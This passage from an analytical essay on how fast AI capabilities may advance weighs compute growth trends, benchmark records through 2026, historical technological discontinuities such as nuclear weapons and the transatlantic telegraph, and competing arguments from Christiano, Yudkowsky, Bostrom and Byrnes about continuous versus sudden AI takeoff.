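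Whether the last year is a surprise depends on which column usefulness follows. If a system with 1% of the compute can do about 1% of the work, hardly anyone will notice it until year 4 or 5. If usefulness follows the last column, the system improves visibly every year. Chess strength behaves like the last column. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) points out that as a chess program's speed repeatedly doubles, the number of positions it examines grows exponentially, while its rating rises in a straight line. Grace also warns that progress that is slowing by one measure is always accelerating by some other.

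The example also shows why large disagreements about how much compute the task needs can have small effects on the predicted date. A sceptic who thinks it needs a thousand times more than this should expect success less than five years later, provided the growth continues.

### How wide the human range is

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for the second assumption, the narrow band, with a diagram. He thought most people picture intelligence as a line with a village idiot near one end and Einstein near the other. He instead drew the two at almost the same point. *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?*, a discussion post that questions the diagram, credits it to both Yudkowsky and Bostrom.

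One argument that machines will pass quickly through the range of human intelligence is that all human brains have nearly the same design. If small changes separate the least intelligent person from the most intelligent, engineers who can build a machine as clever as the first should soon be able to match the second. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* sums up the prediction as "It will be superhuman before you notice it's nearly human", but rejects the argument.

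AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* explains why similar brains don't imply similar abilities. Breaking a random part of a machine often makes it worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. Harmful mutations appear in every human generation and damage some brains more than others, so people would differ in ability even if a better brain were extremely hard to build. Brain-dead people also have brains much like everyone else's, but nobody would infer that a machine at their level is nearly as capable as a living person.

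So we can't tell from the similarity of human brains how long machines will take to cross the range of human ability. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI, collected cases in which machines have already crossed it.

| Task | Machines reach beginner level | Machines reach or pass top human level | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 years |
| English draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 years |
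| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 years |
| StarCraft, a video game | 1998 | about 2019 (high professional level) | about 21 years |
| Recognising objects in photographs | 2012 | 2015 (trained human level) | 3 years |

The dates are approximate. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) ends the chess crossing in 2006, when a program's rating first passed the highest human rating. Ending it with Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997 would make the crossing forty years long. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) uses as its end point a match in which the world champion drew six games against the program Chinook and then withdrew because he was ill. Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) relies on informed guesses for the early programs, which didn't play in tournaments.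 AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) measures the programs only by whether they could beat human players.

Image recognition best fits the narrow-band theory. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), programs spent more than 14 years below the level of an untrained person and then passed a trained one within three. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and a program gets five guesses at what each one contains. The untrained standard was the median score of five volunteers, 81% correct. The trained standard was one person's error rate of 5.1%. Labelling ImageNet photographs isn't a popular activity, so nobody knows how well the most talented people could do it, and the true human range may be wider than the one that programs crossed in three years. Programs that diagnose diabetic retinopathy,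 an eye disease, from photographs took longer, about ten years to get from just below expert level to expert level, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*.

Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) found this kind of evidence very convincing and Yudkowsky's argument hard to give up, and looked for ways to reconcile them. A reader's comment on Grace's *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’* (2015) suggests one way. A chess champion differs from a beginner in training as well as intelligence, and people may choose competitive games because practice matters so much in them. The range of chess skill could then be wide even if the range of general intelligence were narrow. This is a good objection to using games as evidence, but it doesn't show that the range of general intelligence is narrow.

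Yudkowsky has since conceded that he underestimated how long AI would take to get from the apparent level of a village idiot to that of Einstein. He added that it still took less than 7% of AI's 75-year history.

### Measuring the range in doublings

How many years machines take to cross the human range depends on how fast inputs such as computing power are growing, so past crossings that took decades don't imply that future ones will. The chess record is therefore more useful when measured in doublings of computing power than in years.

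Moravec reported that chess programs rose from a rating of about 800 to over 2,700 in forty years, while the number of move sequences they could examine grew ten-million-fold, or about 23 doublings. Grace's 2015 essay puts the gain from each hardware doubling at 30 to 60 rating points. Hardware would then account for roughly 700 to 1,400 of the 1,900 points, and better programs for the rest. If computing power grows 4.5-fold a year, it doubles every five and a half months, and 23 doublings take less than eleven years. If software also improved correspondingly faster, programs would cross the same range of chess ratings in less than eleven years instead of forty.

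General AI might also gain more from each doubling than chess programs did. Grace made a very rough calculation from human brains. Brain size correlates with intelligence at about one third, and its standard deviation is about 10% of the average. Doubling a brain's size would therefore increase it by about seven standard deviations, which would imply a gain of about two standard deviations in intelligence, or perhaps 300 rating points. At 300 points a doubling, a machine would cross 1,900 points in a little over six doublings, or about three years at today's growth. Each step of this calculation is weak, and Grace calls the correlations problematic. People with larger brains may also differ in nutrition or health, so we can't infer from the correlation what a larger brain would do by itself.

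Grace's 2013 report provides broader evidence on how software improves. She looked at six areas where progress is easy to measure:

- Programs that solve logical satisfiability problems, which ask whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a set of conditions, became 5–15% better each year in competitions.
- Chess programs gained about 50 rating points a year for four decades.
- Go programs gained about one stone a year for three decades. A stone is the unit of handicap in Go.
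- The largest number that anyone had factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades, while computing power grew ten-thousand-fold.
- In physics simulations, about half the improvement came from hardware, and some programs for industrial planning problems doubled in speed every year.
- In machine learning, gains in percentage accuracy shrank steeply, although some vision tasks had recently sped up.

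Overall, gains from better algorithms were 50–100% as large as gains from hardware, and most of the curves were fairly smooth from year to year. A later chess test attributed a somewhat larger share to software. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* ran a 2013 version of Stockfish with eight times the computing power, the increase available to buyers by 2021. It attributed 30–50% of the period's rating gains to compute and 50–70% to algorithms.

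Grace warned that her sample probably makes progress look faster than it usually is, because researchers publicise the problems they do well on. Her data also stop just as deep learning was becoming successful, and AI Impacts later noted that machine learning had sped up since she wrote. Smooth progress in chess is good evidence that many small improvements can add up to superhuman ability, but it couldn't have shown the change after 2012.

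### The record since 2023

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, publishes the broadest current measure. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many benchmarks into one score for each model. The units are arbitrary. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and the next model to beat it, almost a year later, scored only 126.5. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. According to Epoch AI, the best score has since risen in a straight line at 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Another Epoch page, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, dates the acceleration to April 2024 and puts the new rate at about 15 points a year, some 90% faster than before. The older rate was therefore between 6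 and 8 points a year, depending on the comparison.

Adding 14 points a year to GPT-5's score gives a forecast of 165 for September 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 that month, according to Epoch AI (September 2026). The two-point difference is small given the uncertainty in individual scores. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, the record holder in June 2026, is more than six points wide, or almost half a year of progress, so the index can't detect a jump much smaller than that.

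Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the change of pace more formally by fitting eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series and checking how well each one predicted later results. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. On all three, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with a one-off jump between them. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. Several curves that keep getting steeper did nearly as well, so the data can't rule out continuing acceleration.

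Progress on the fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, didn't speed up. The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can easily use reinforcement learning. Progress in other areas may have been slower. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) introduced a complex board game in which AI systems still struggle to learn from experience.

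METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) reports that this length, called the model's time horizon, was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, which multiplies it by 3.6 a year, but every 89 days since 2024, which multiplies it by 17 a year. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) put the doubling time at 4.2 months for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, or about a sevenfold increase a year.

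METR's tasks are no longer long enough to measure the best models. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 16 hours or more and warned that measurements above that length are unreliable with its current tasks. The series therefore can't show whether progress has slowed or sped up since then.

### Sudden scores on a steady trend

Scores on individual benchmarks have risen much more abruptly than the index. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems compiled by Epoch. At its launch in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% that month and that Epoch declared the test saturated. Between the two scores, Epoch corrected the problems and cut their number to 43 (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*,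 Epoch AI, June 2026), so some of the improvement may come from the corrections.

Scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. People can solve all of its environments. The best model scored 0.5% when the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. In September the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, which are the software that passes information between the model and the puzzle. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for managing the model's context. The foundation treats the Standard score as the comparable figure, and by that measure the benchmark isn't yet saturated.

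These jumps are compatible with a steadily rising index. Epoch AI built its mathematics index on a standard formula from educational testing, in which a model's chance of answering a question correctly is 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a determines how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. When ability is well below b, the score is close to zero and further progress hardly changes it. The score then rises quickly as ability passes b.

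The table applies the formula to an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 160 and a sharpness of 0.3 per index point. The last two columns show the time needed to reach each score from an ability of 132.

| Ability | Score | At 14 points a year | At 6 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 | 0.02% | start | start |
| 146 | 1.5% | 1 year | 2.3 years |
| 160 | 50% | 2 years | 4.7 years |
| 174 | 98.5% | 3 years | 7 years |

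Ability rises by the same amount every year, but nearly all the visible improvement comes in the second and third years. At the slower rate, the rise from 1.5% to 98.5% takes almost five years instead of two.

The real scores fit this picture fairly well. At a sharpness of 0.3, the rise on FrontierMath Tier 4 would require a gain of about 22 index points, and the record index value rose by nearly 20 over the same period. A slightly higher sharpness would explain the whole rise. ARC-AGI-3 is harder to fit because its scores, under the formula, imply that ability rose more than three times as much between March and July as between July and September, while the three models' index values are roughly evenly spaced. A single curve can fit all three comparable scores only if the true index value of Claude Opus 5 is near the top of Epoch's interval. Three scores are also a weak test of the formula,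 because each benchmark can have its own difficulty and sharpness.

Benchmark designers add to the effect by usually picking problems that current models can't solve, because they would learn little from an easy test. Scores on a new benchmark therefore often start near zero, even though its difficulty is only slightly above the best models' ability. That ability grows by 14 points a year, so models soon catch up.

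### What the theory leaves unexplained

The faster progress since 2024 is a problem for the simplest version of the theory, which assumes constant growth. In December 2024, OpenAI's o1 scored 7.5 points above the best model without reasoning on Epoch's index, a small jump equal to about fifteen months of progress at the older rate. The faster growth rate mattered more. A forecast extending the line from Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 6 points a year would have been a record of about 143 in September 2026, some 24 points too low.

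Defenders of the theory can reply that the inputs changed, since developers began to use far more compute for reinforcement learning and for running the models. That fits the timing, but Epoch points out that several changes happened within a few months of one another, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. The explanation also came after the event, and no one in 2023 could have predicted from a steady growth curve that a more productive use of compute was a year away.

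The theory would be in doubt if developers continued to multiply compute for several years and broad indexes stopped rising, or if a small increase in compute produced a large gain across many unrelated tasks. It allows for a slowdown, because the inputs can't grow at this rate forever. Six more years of growth at 4.5 times a year would make training runs about 8,000 times larger than today's, and developers would have to pay for whatever part of that increase cheaper and better chips didn't cover.

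Growth of this kind also doesn't speed up when machines reach human level. In the worked example, the system has 100% of the compute it needs after about six years and 450% a year later, which is the same 4.5-fold annual growth as at the start. Such growth can make the arrival of capable machines surprising, but progress afterward would be explosive only if the growth factor itself increased.

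## How often other technologies have jumped

Some technologies have broken sharply with their past trends. A forecaster who knew only that AI is a technology could start by asking how often this happens. The main attempt to count such breaks is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last revised substantially in 2020.

### Turning a jump into years

According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty, and searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises, gathering about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped. For each suggestion they took up, they looked for historical data on something measurable, such as the pounds of cotton one person could clean in a day, and they left out many for lack of data. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace,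 2020) gives the number of trends studied as 37 in one place and 38 in another, and uses 38 in its detailed counts.

For each new record, the researchers divided the gain since the last record by the average yearly gain before it, then subtracted the years that had passed. Suppose a metric had been growing by two a year, reached 600 five years ago, and now stands at 800. The gain of 200 would have taken 100 years at the old rate, so subtracting the five years that passed gives a jump of 95 years. Because of the subtraction, a century of stagnation followed by all the progress expected in that century doesn't count as a jump.

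The size of a jump, measured in years of earlier progress, depends heavily on the curve that researchers assume. Before 1945, explosives had gone from about half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice its power in roughly a thousand years. On an exponential curve, that is two doublings, or one every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times the power of TNT, which is 11 more doublings, or some 5,600 years of progress at that rate. AI Impacts estimates about 7,000 years. On a straight line, the same jump would equal about three million years of progress.

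Old records are also sparse, so a new data point can be far from the best guess without being surprising. Two cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, each count as a jump of more than a thousand years, but the researchers may not know about the machines that came before them. The researchers therefore called a jump "robust" only if, in their judgment, it clearly departed from an established trend.

### Ten jumps of more than a century

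Ten events produced robust jumps of more than a century of progress. The sizes below come from AI Impacts, which gives no exact figure for the bridge.

| Event | Metric | Change | Size in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | 13 m to 62.5 m | over 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Ship size | About five times the weight of any earlier ship | about 400 |
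| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | Over a week to a few hours | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message | Far faster than the first cable | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | A shell reached about 42 km | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | About four times the fastest liner | 351 |
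| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | 564 m to 1,067 m | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | 2 to 4,500 times TNT | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 288 knots to about 10,000 | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | About 30 to over 90 kelvin | 140 |

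The Great Eastern is the most doubtful entry. AI Impacts had no full record of the world's largest ships, so it compared the Great Eastern with the Royal Navy's largest. Those warships had been growing faster and faster, along a curve that reaches infinite size in the late 1860s if you extend it. The Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. But ships didn't keep growing along it. The Great Eastern lost money for years, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for about four decades.

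Five more events produced robust jumps of between ten and a hundred years ahead of trend: the warship HMS Warrior in 1860, the Eiffel Tower (54 years), the Fairey Delta 2 jet in 1956 (19 years), metal pellets that a rocket shot into space in 1957 (35 years) and the Burj Khalifa skyscraper (90 years). Another 48 events beat their trends by at least ten years, but those trends were too unclear for the jumps to mean much.

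Many famous inventions didn't produce a jump. Penicillin didn't cut American syphilis cases or deaths by more than ten years' worth of progress at the earlier rate, because doctors already had an effective drug, though an unpleasant one. The capacity of communication lines, multiplied by their length, grew smoothly from 1840 to 2015. Particle accelerators also improved smoothly. After the printing press was invented, book production began to double every 43 years instead of every 104, but the number of books at that point was not unusually far above its noisy trend. AlexNet, the image-recognition program of 2012, was only a few years ahead of the earlier trend, which was based on a very short record.

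### Why these counts are not base rates

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one robust jump of more than a century of progress. The researchers picked these trends because somebody suspected a jump, so AI Impacts treats the 32% as at best an upper bound on how common such jumps are.

*A prior for technological discontinuities* uses a less biased sample of 50 technologies, chosen more or less at random, and finds a big discontinuity in 4 to 12 of them, or 8% to 24%. If a technology jumps at some point, the chance that it does so in any given year is roughly 1%. Multiplying the two gives a yearly chance of 0.08% to 0.24% for a technology we know nothing else about. This roughly agrees with AI Impacts' average of 0.1% a year for large robust jumps, although the two studies define a large jump differently.

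At 0.1% a year, the chance of a large jump in the next decade is about 1%. But Grace reports that large robust jumps accounted for about 14% of the progress in an average trend. Both figures can be true because a rare jump can equal many years of ordinary progress. For example, if a metric rises by one unit a year for 860 years and then by 140 units at once, jumps occur in about 0.1% of its years but account for 14% of its progress.

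For AI, the 14% is often the more relevant figure. The question is usually whether machines will pass some level of ability, such as that of a human researcher, during a jump, and a single jump covers many levels. The 1% would be a good guide only if AI made no more progress in a decade than an ordinary technology does. Both figures come from a sample of suspected jumps, so both are probably too high for a typical trend. AI could still be an exception if it shares the circumstances in which jumps tend to occur.

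### Circumstances that go with jumps

The clearest pattern is that the frequency of jumps varies with what the metric measures. AI Impacts separated measures of how well a product does its job from measures of features, which are desirable but not the main purpose of the work.

| Kind of metric | Trends | Jumps of ten years or more per trend | Trends with a jump of a century or more |
|---|---|---|---|
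| Product features, such as ship size | 16 | 4.6 | 11 |
| Technical features, such as light intensity | 8 | 1.0 | 3 |
| Product performance, such as cotton cleaned per person per day | 6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| All others | 8 | 0.6 | 1 |

These counts include jumps that weren't robust, such as the altitude reached by shells from the Paris Gun. The gun was inaccurate, its payload was small, and its barrel needed frequent replacement, but the German army wanted to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away. Engineers could perhaps have fired a shell that high years earlier if anyone had wanted to. Large companies compete to improve general ability in AI, so it isn't neglected in this way, though a particular benchmark may well be until a developer decides to train for it.

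Several jumps occurred because a technology had to meet one requirement before its other strengths mattered. Aeroplanes became faster every year after 1903, but their speed did not matter for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. The Wright brothers' first aircraft flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of a record-breaking liner in 1909. By the time aeroplanes could fly far enough, they were about four times as fast as ships.

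Basic physics determines the size of the jump for missiles. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it has to leave the ground fast enough to coast to its target. If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile launched at 45 degrees with speed v travels a distance R = v²/g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Its horizontal speed is v/√2, which equals √(gR/2). For 1,600 miles, that is about 6,900 knots, compared with the previous record of 288 knots for carrying a weapon across the Atlantic. Any ballistic missile that could cross the ocean would therefore be much faster than the aircraft that held the record. As Grace notes, an observer who followed rocket speeds could have predicted this jump.

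This could easily apply to AI. AI Impacts gives the example of self-driving cars, which may be far better than people at noticing bicycles by the time they are safe enough to drive everywhere. Bicycle safety could then jump when the cars become common. People can avoid some jumps of this kind by using a machine's strengths early, as drivers already do with computer navigation. But they can't use a computer's speed on a task where a person has to approve every step.

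Nuclear weapons and the new superconductors came from physical effects that scientists had only recently discovered or understood. Most physicists thought theory ruled out superconduction above about 30 kelvin, until a ceramic superconducted at about that temperature in 1986 and a related one did so above 90 kelvin a year later. An equally unexpected discovery is possible in AI, but we can't estimate its probability from the smooth progress of existing methods. Similarly, nobody could have predicted nuclear weapons from the slow improvement of chemical explosives.

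A sudden increase in spending also played a part. The Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than earlier research on explosives. AI developers, by contrast, have been increasing their spending for years. A government project could still concentrate the effort, but it would start from a much higher level of spending than the physicists of 1940 did.

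Jumps were also more common in irregular trends. All ten trends that looked linear at some times and exponential at others contained a jump, compared with about half of the 20 that kept one shape. Epoch's capability index has followed a straight line since 2024, which makes a large jump somewhat less likely, although two years is a short record.

Jumps also tend to come with faster growth. Fifteen of the trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of these a change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year. Grace made this count quickly and advises checking it further. If the count is right, a jump in AI would give reason to expect rapid progress afterward, whether or not AI can improve itself. OpenAI's first reasoning models fit this pattern, with a modest jump followed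 by faster growth.

### A jump that physicists predicted

Nuclear weapons made the largest jump in the table, and physicists had a theory of it years in advance. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who expected to get power from splitting atoms was talking "moonshine". He had good reasons to think so, because experimenters split nuclei by firing protons at them. Nuclei repel protons, so nearly all the protons missed, and the process used far more energy than it released.

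In London, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and soon thought of a way around the problem. Neutrons carry no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction could start two more. Szilard applied for a patent in 1934, but he didn't know of any element that behaved this way.

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium hit by neutrons produced barium, a much lighter element. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch realised that the nucleus had split, and calculated that each fission released about 200 million electronvolts, tens of millions of times the energy of a typical chemical reaction between atoms. By spring 1939, teams in Paris and New York had found that each fission released more than two neutrons on average.

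That didn't guarantee a chain reaction, because many neutrons escape from the material or enter nuclei without splitting them. The reproduction factor k, which accounts for these losses, is the average number of new fissions each fission causes. After n generations, one neutron has become k^n neutrons.

| Reproduction factor k | After 100 generations | After 1,000 generations | Level with a steady neutron source |
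|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.003% | practically none | 10 times the source |
| 0.99 | 37% | 0.004% | 100 times the source |
| 0.999 | 90% | 37% | 1,000 times the source |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | rises without limit |
| 1.001 | 1.1 times | 2.7 times | rises without limit |
| 1.01 | 2.7 times | about 21,000 times | rises without limit |

Raising k by 2%, from 0.99 to 1.01, turns a reaction that dies out into one that multiplies 21,000-fold. An observer who saw only the result would have no warning, but the physicists had one, shown in the last column. If a source adds S neutrons in every generation, the pile contains S new neutrons, kS descended from the previous batch, k²S from the batch before that, and so on, for a total of S/(1 − k). The neutron count therefore climbs as k approaches 1, and its inverse falls steadily towards zero.

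Enrico Fermi used this fact to plan the first reactor. His group built its first large test pile from uranium and graphite at Columbia University in 1941, and calculated from it that k would be 0.87 even if the pile were infinitely large. Purer materials later raised this value above 1. After that the team mainly needed a bigger pile, because neutrons escape through the surface and a larger pile has less surface relative to its volume. In Chicago in late 1942 they stacked the reactor layer by layer, measured the neutrons as they went, and predicted that it would become self-sustaining at about the 56th or 57th layer. They finished the 57th on the night of 1 December, and the reactor ran the next day.

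Growth was still slow after Fermi's reactor crossed the threshold. The reactor ran at a k of about 1.0006, so the neutron count took about 1,150 generations to double. A small share of neutrons appear only seconds after a fission, which stretches the average generation to about a tenth of a second, so each doubling took about two minutes. In a bomb, k is close to 2 and a generation lasts about a hundred-millionth of a second. The roughly 80 doublings needed to split a kilogram of uranium take less than a millionth of a second. The theory must include the length of a generation as well as k to distinguish a controllable reactor from an explosion.

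By 1942 Fermi's team could measure k below the threshold, forecast when it would pass 1, and check the forecast within weeks. Earlier estimates of the threshold for a bomb were much less accurate. In 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb would need about 600 grams of uranium-235, the form that splits most easily. They were right that a threshold existed, but the true figure for a bare sphere is about 50 kilograms, more than eighty times their estimate.

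Some writers have compared self-improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction. To support that comparison with equally strong evidence, somebody would have to find a quantity like k, the average number of new fissions each fission causes, and measure it while it was still below 1.

### Whether a slightly worse version comes first

Christiano's general argument for continuity is that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself. If many people want the thing, and the worse version is nearly as useful, somebody will build the worse version first. Applied to AI, the argument implies that the world will have changed a great deal before the most capable systems arrive. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* quotes his expectation that "merely very powerful" AI will come before incredibly powerful AI, and defines continuous progress this way instead of using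 the older contrast between fast and slow.

Most of the historical jumps fail at least one of the argument's three conditions. Few people were competing to build enormous ships when Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed the Great Eastern. A telegraph cable that stops a mile short of Ireland is easier to lay than a complete one, but it is useless. A uranium bomb with slightly too little uranium is also useless, and Christiano considers nuclear weapons the biggest exception to his rule.

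Even there, the jump depends on what we measure. The Nagasaki bomb weighed about 4.7 tonnes and exploded with the force of about 21,000 tonnes of TNT, which accounts for the factor of 4,500. But AI Impacts found no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar. It suggests that, in general, manufacturers will spend more to reach a valuable threshold. If guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets flew faster than 500 metres a second, manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Speed would then jump without a similar jump in value for money. This works only if manufacturers know about the threshold and have time to spend the money, and Szilard's contemporaries had neither the knowledge nor the time before 1939.

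Critics of the continuity argument reply that some systems, such as word processors, don't work until every part is in place. Steam engines are a good counterexample to any such general rule. Thomas Savery's pump of 1698 had no piston. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 had one but wasted most of its steam, because it heated and cooled the same cylinder on every stroke. It still pumped water out of mines for half a century before James Watt added a separate condenser. Mine owners bought both engines even though each lacked a part that later engineers considered essential.

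The comparison between humans and chimpanzees is harder for Christiano to answer, and he regards it as the best argument against him. A chimpanzee brain is in many ways only slightly worse than a human brain, but chimpanzees don't do science. He replies that evolution wasn't selecting for scientific ability and would have produced chimpanzees that were better at science if it had been, whereas AI developers select for useful work at every stage. This reply is persuasive where developers can measure usefulness and train for it, but weaker for an ability that nobody knows how to train until the last necessary component is available. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

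So far AI has looked more like the steam engine than the telegraph cable, because millions of people already use language models for work even though the models don't learn from experience while they run, which may be an essential part of general intelligence. If developers add that ability to these systems, the gain will start from a high level, so it can't be a sudden emergence in Garfinkel's sense, though it could still be a large jump.

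## One missing idea and hardware that is already there

Steady growth can take people by surprise without any real jump. A missing idea could cause a real one if researchers found it after the world had already built the computers to exploit it. The argument has four premises:

1. General intelligence depends on one or a few fairly simple principles.
2. Until researchers find those principles, their work produces only narrow systems, however much effort they put in.
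3. When somebody finds them, there is already enough hardware to run them at scale.
4. Little further work separates the first crude version from a very powerful one.

If all four premises hold, capability jumps soon after the discovery. We should expect a field that lacks its main idea to produce only narrow tools for decades, so the AI winters don't count against the theory. Writers often leave the fourth premise unstated, but the jump depends on it. If the first working version needed twenty years of refinement, progress would be gradual however much hardware was available.

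### Overhangs and recalcitrance

Bostrom set out the usual framework for this argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In his formula, which *Foom & Doom 1* cites, a machine's intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is roughly the skilled effort that goes into improving the machine, and recalcitrance is the effort each step of improvement takes. Progress can therefore speed up because people work harder or because the work gets easier, as it would if someone found a missing idea. Bostrom thought that if the lack of one insight had held researchers up for a long time, finding it might take a machine from below human level to far above it without stopping in between.

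A hardware overhang makes the jump larger. Suppose a laboratory owns 100,000 AI chips on the day it discovers how to build a machine as capable as a human researcher, and its stock of chips doubles every year.

| Chips needed per machine | Machines it can run at first | Time until it can run 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | none |
| 100 | 1,000 | 6.6 years |
| 10,000 | 10 | 13.3 years |
| 1,000,000 | none for 3.3 years | 19.9 years |

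The laboratory gains the equivalent of a large university system overnight in the first case and one small team in the third. Better software could shorten the wait, but the size of the initial jump depends on how much compute the new method needs. Bostrom also described a content overhang, meaning the books and web pages that a machine could learn from as soon as it could understand them.

### Byrnes's brain-like algorithm

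Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gave a detailed modern version of the theory in *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025). He thinks intelligence has a fairly simple core that large language models lack, and his main evidence is the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. He regards the cortex as a single learning algorithm, more or less uniform across 100 million repeating units. Humans with the same brain design went on to invent farming, science and rockets, none of which our ancestors needed on the savannah.

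The instructions for building the brain also have to fit in the genome. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, or roughly 750 megabytes for the entire body. This is good evidence that the brain's learning algorithm is compact, but a compact algorithm can still be very hard to find. Byrnes accepts that researchers haven't figured out how the cortex works despite decades of effort and billions of dollars. He compares the search to proving the Riemann hypothesis in mathematics, which no one has done even with a $1 million prize on offer, though the proof might turn out to be short.

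Byrnes guesses that one consumer gaming card could both train a human-level machine from scratch and run it at human speed. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* treats the human brain's computation as an upper bound on what such a machine would need. If the card does 10^14 operations a second, which was also Moravec's figure for the brain, twenty years of learning at human speed would take about 6 × 10^22 operations. The largest training runs of 2025 used more than 1,500 times as much, so if Byrnes is right, a large hardware overhang already exists.

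He also expects only 0 to 30 person-years of research between the first result that looks relevant to AGI and a machine that outperforms people in essentially every field. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of work in two years, which is also the longest delay he expects. At the low end, a single training run could close that gap. He contrasts this with the scenario *AI 2027*, in which the same gap takes millions of person-years of research. Five thousand researchers would need 200 years for each million, so that scenario depends on AI systems doing most of the work. Byrnes's scenario doesn't depend on AI systems doing the research, because the jump is nearly over before the machine can do good research on AI.

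Byrnes expects so little extra work because a brain-like system would learn differently from a language model. Language models imitate human writing, which quickly gives them much of what people already know but makes further progress harder. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, so it would look unimpressive for longer, but the process that took it to human level would probably take it further. If its developers got stuck on details, they could also consult about 100,000 papers on how the brain works.

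A follower of Christiano would object that developers could compensate for a weak design by running it fast or running many copies. Useful systems would then appear well before human-level ones. Byrnes replies that this gives gradual progress only if some other obstacle is slow to remove. That obstacle would have to let the new method do impressive things but keep it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he can't think of one.

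The need for real-world experience could plausibly slow learning. A system that learns by running a factory or treating patients has to wait for the results, and faster chips don't shorten a drug trial. Byrnes expects training to adult human level to take a couple of weeks once developers run it in parallel on many chips. That seems possible for subjects a machine can learn from text or simulation, but much less likely for subjects that require real-world experience. He presents his figures for hardware and research time as guesses, and they are too uncertain to support a forecast.

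### Humans and chimpanzees

The human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. The two lineages separated some six or seven million years ago, and their genomes, each about 3 billion letters long, have about 35 million single-letter differences, most of which probably have no effect. Only humans do science, so supporters of the missing-idea theory infer that a small improvement in a mind's design can enormously increase what it achieves.

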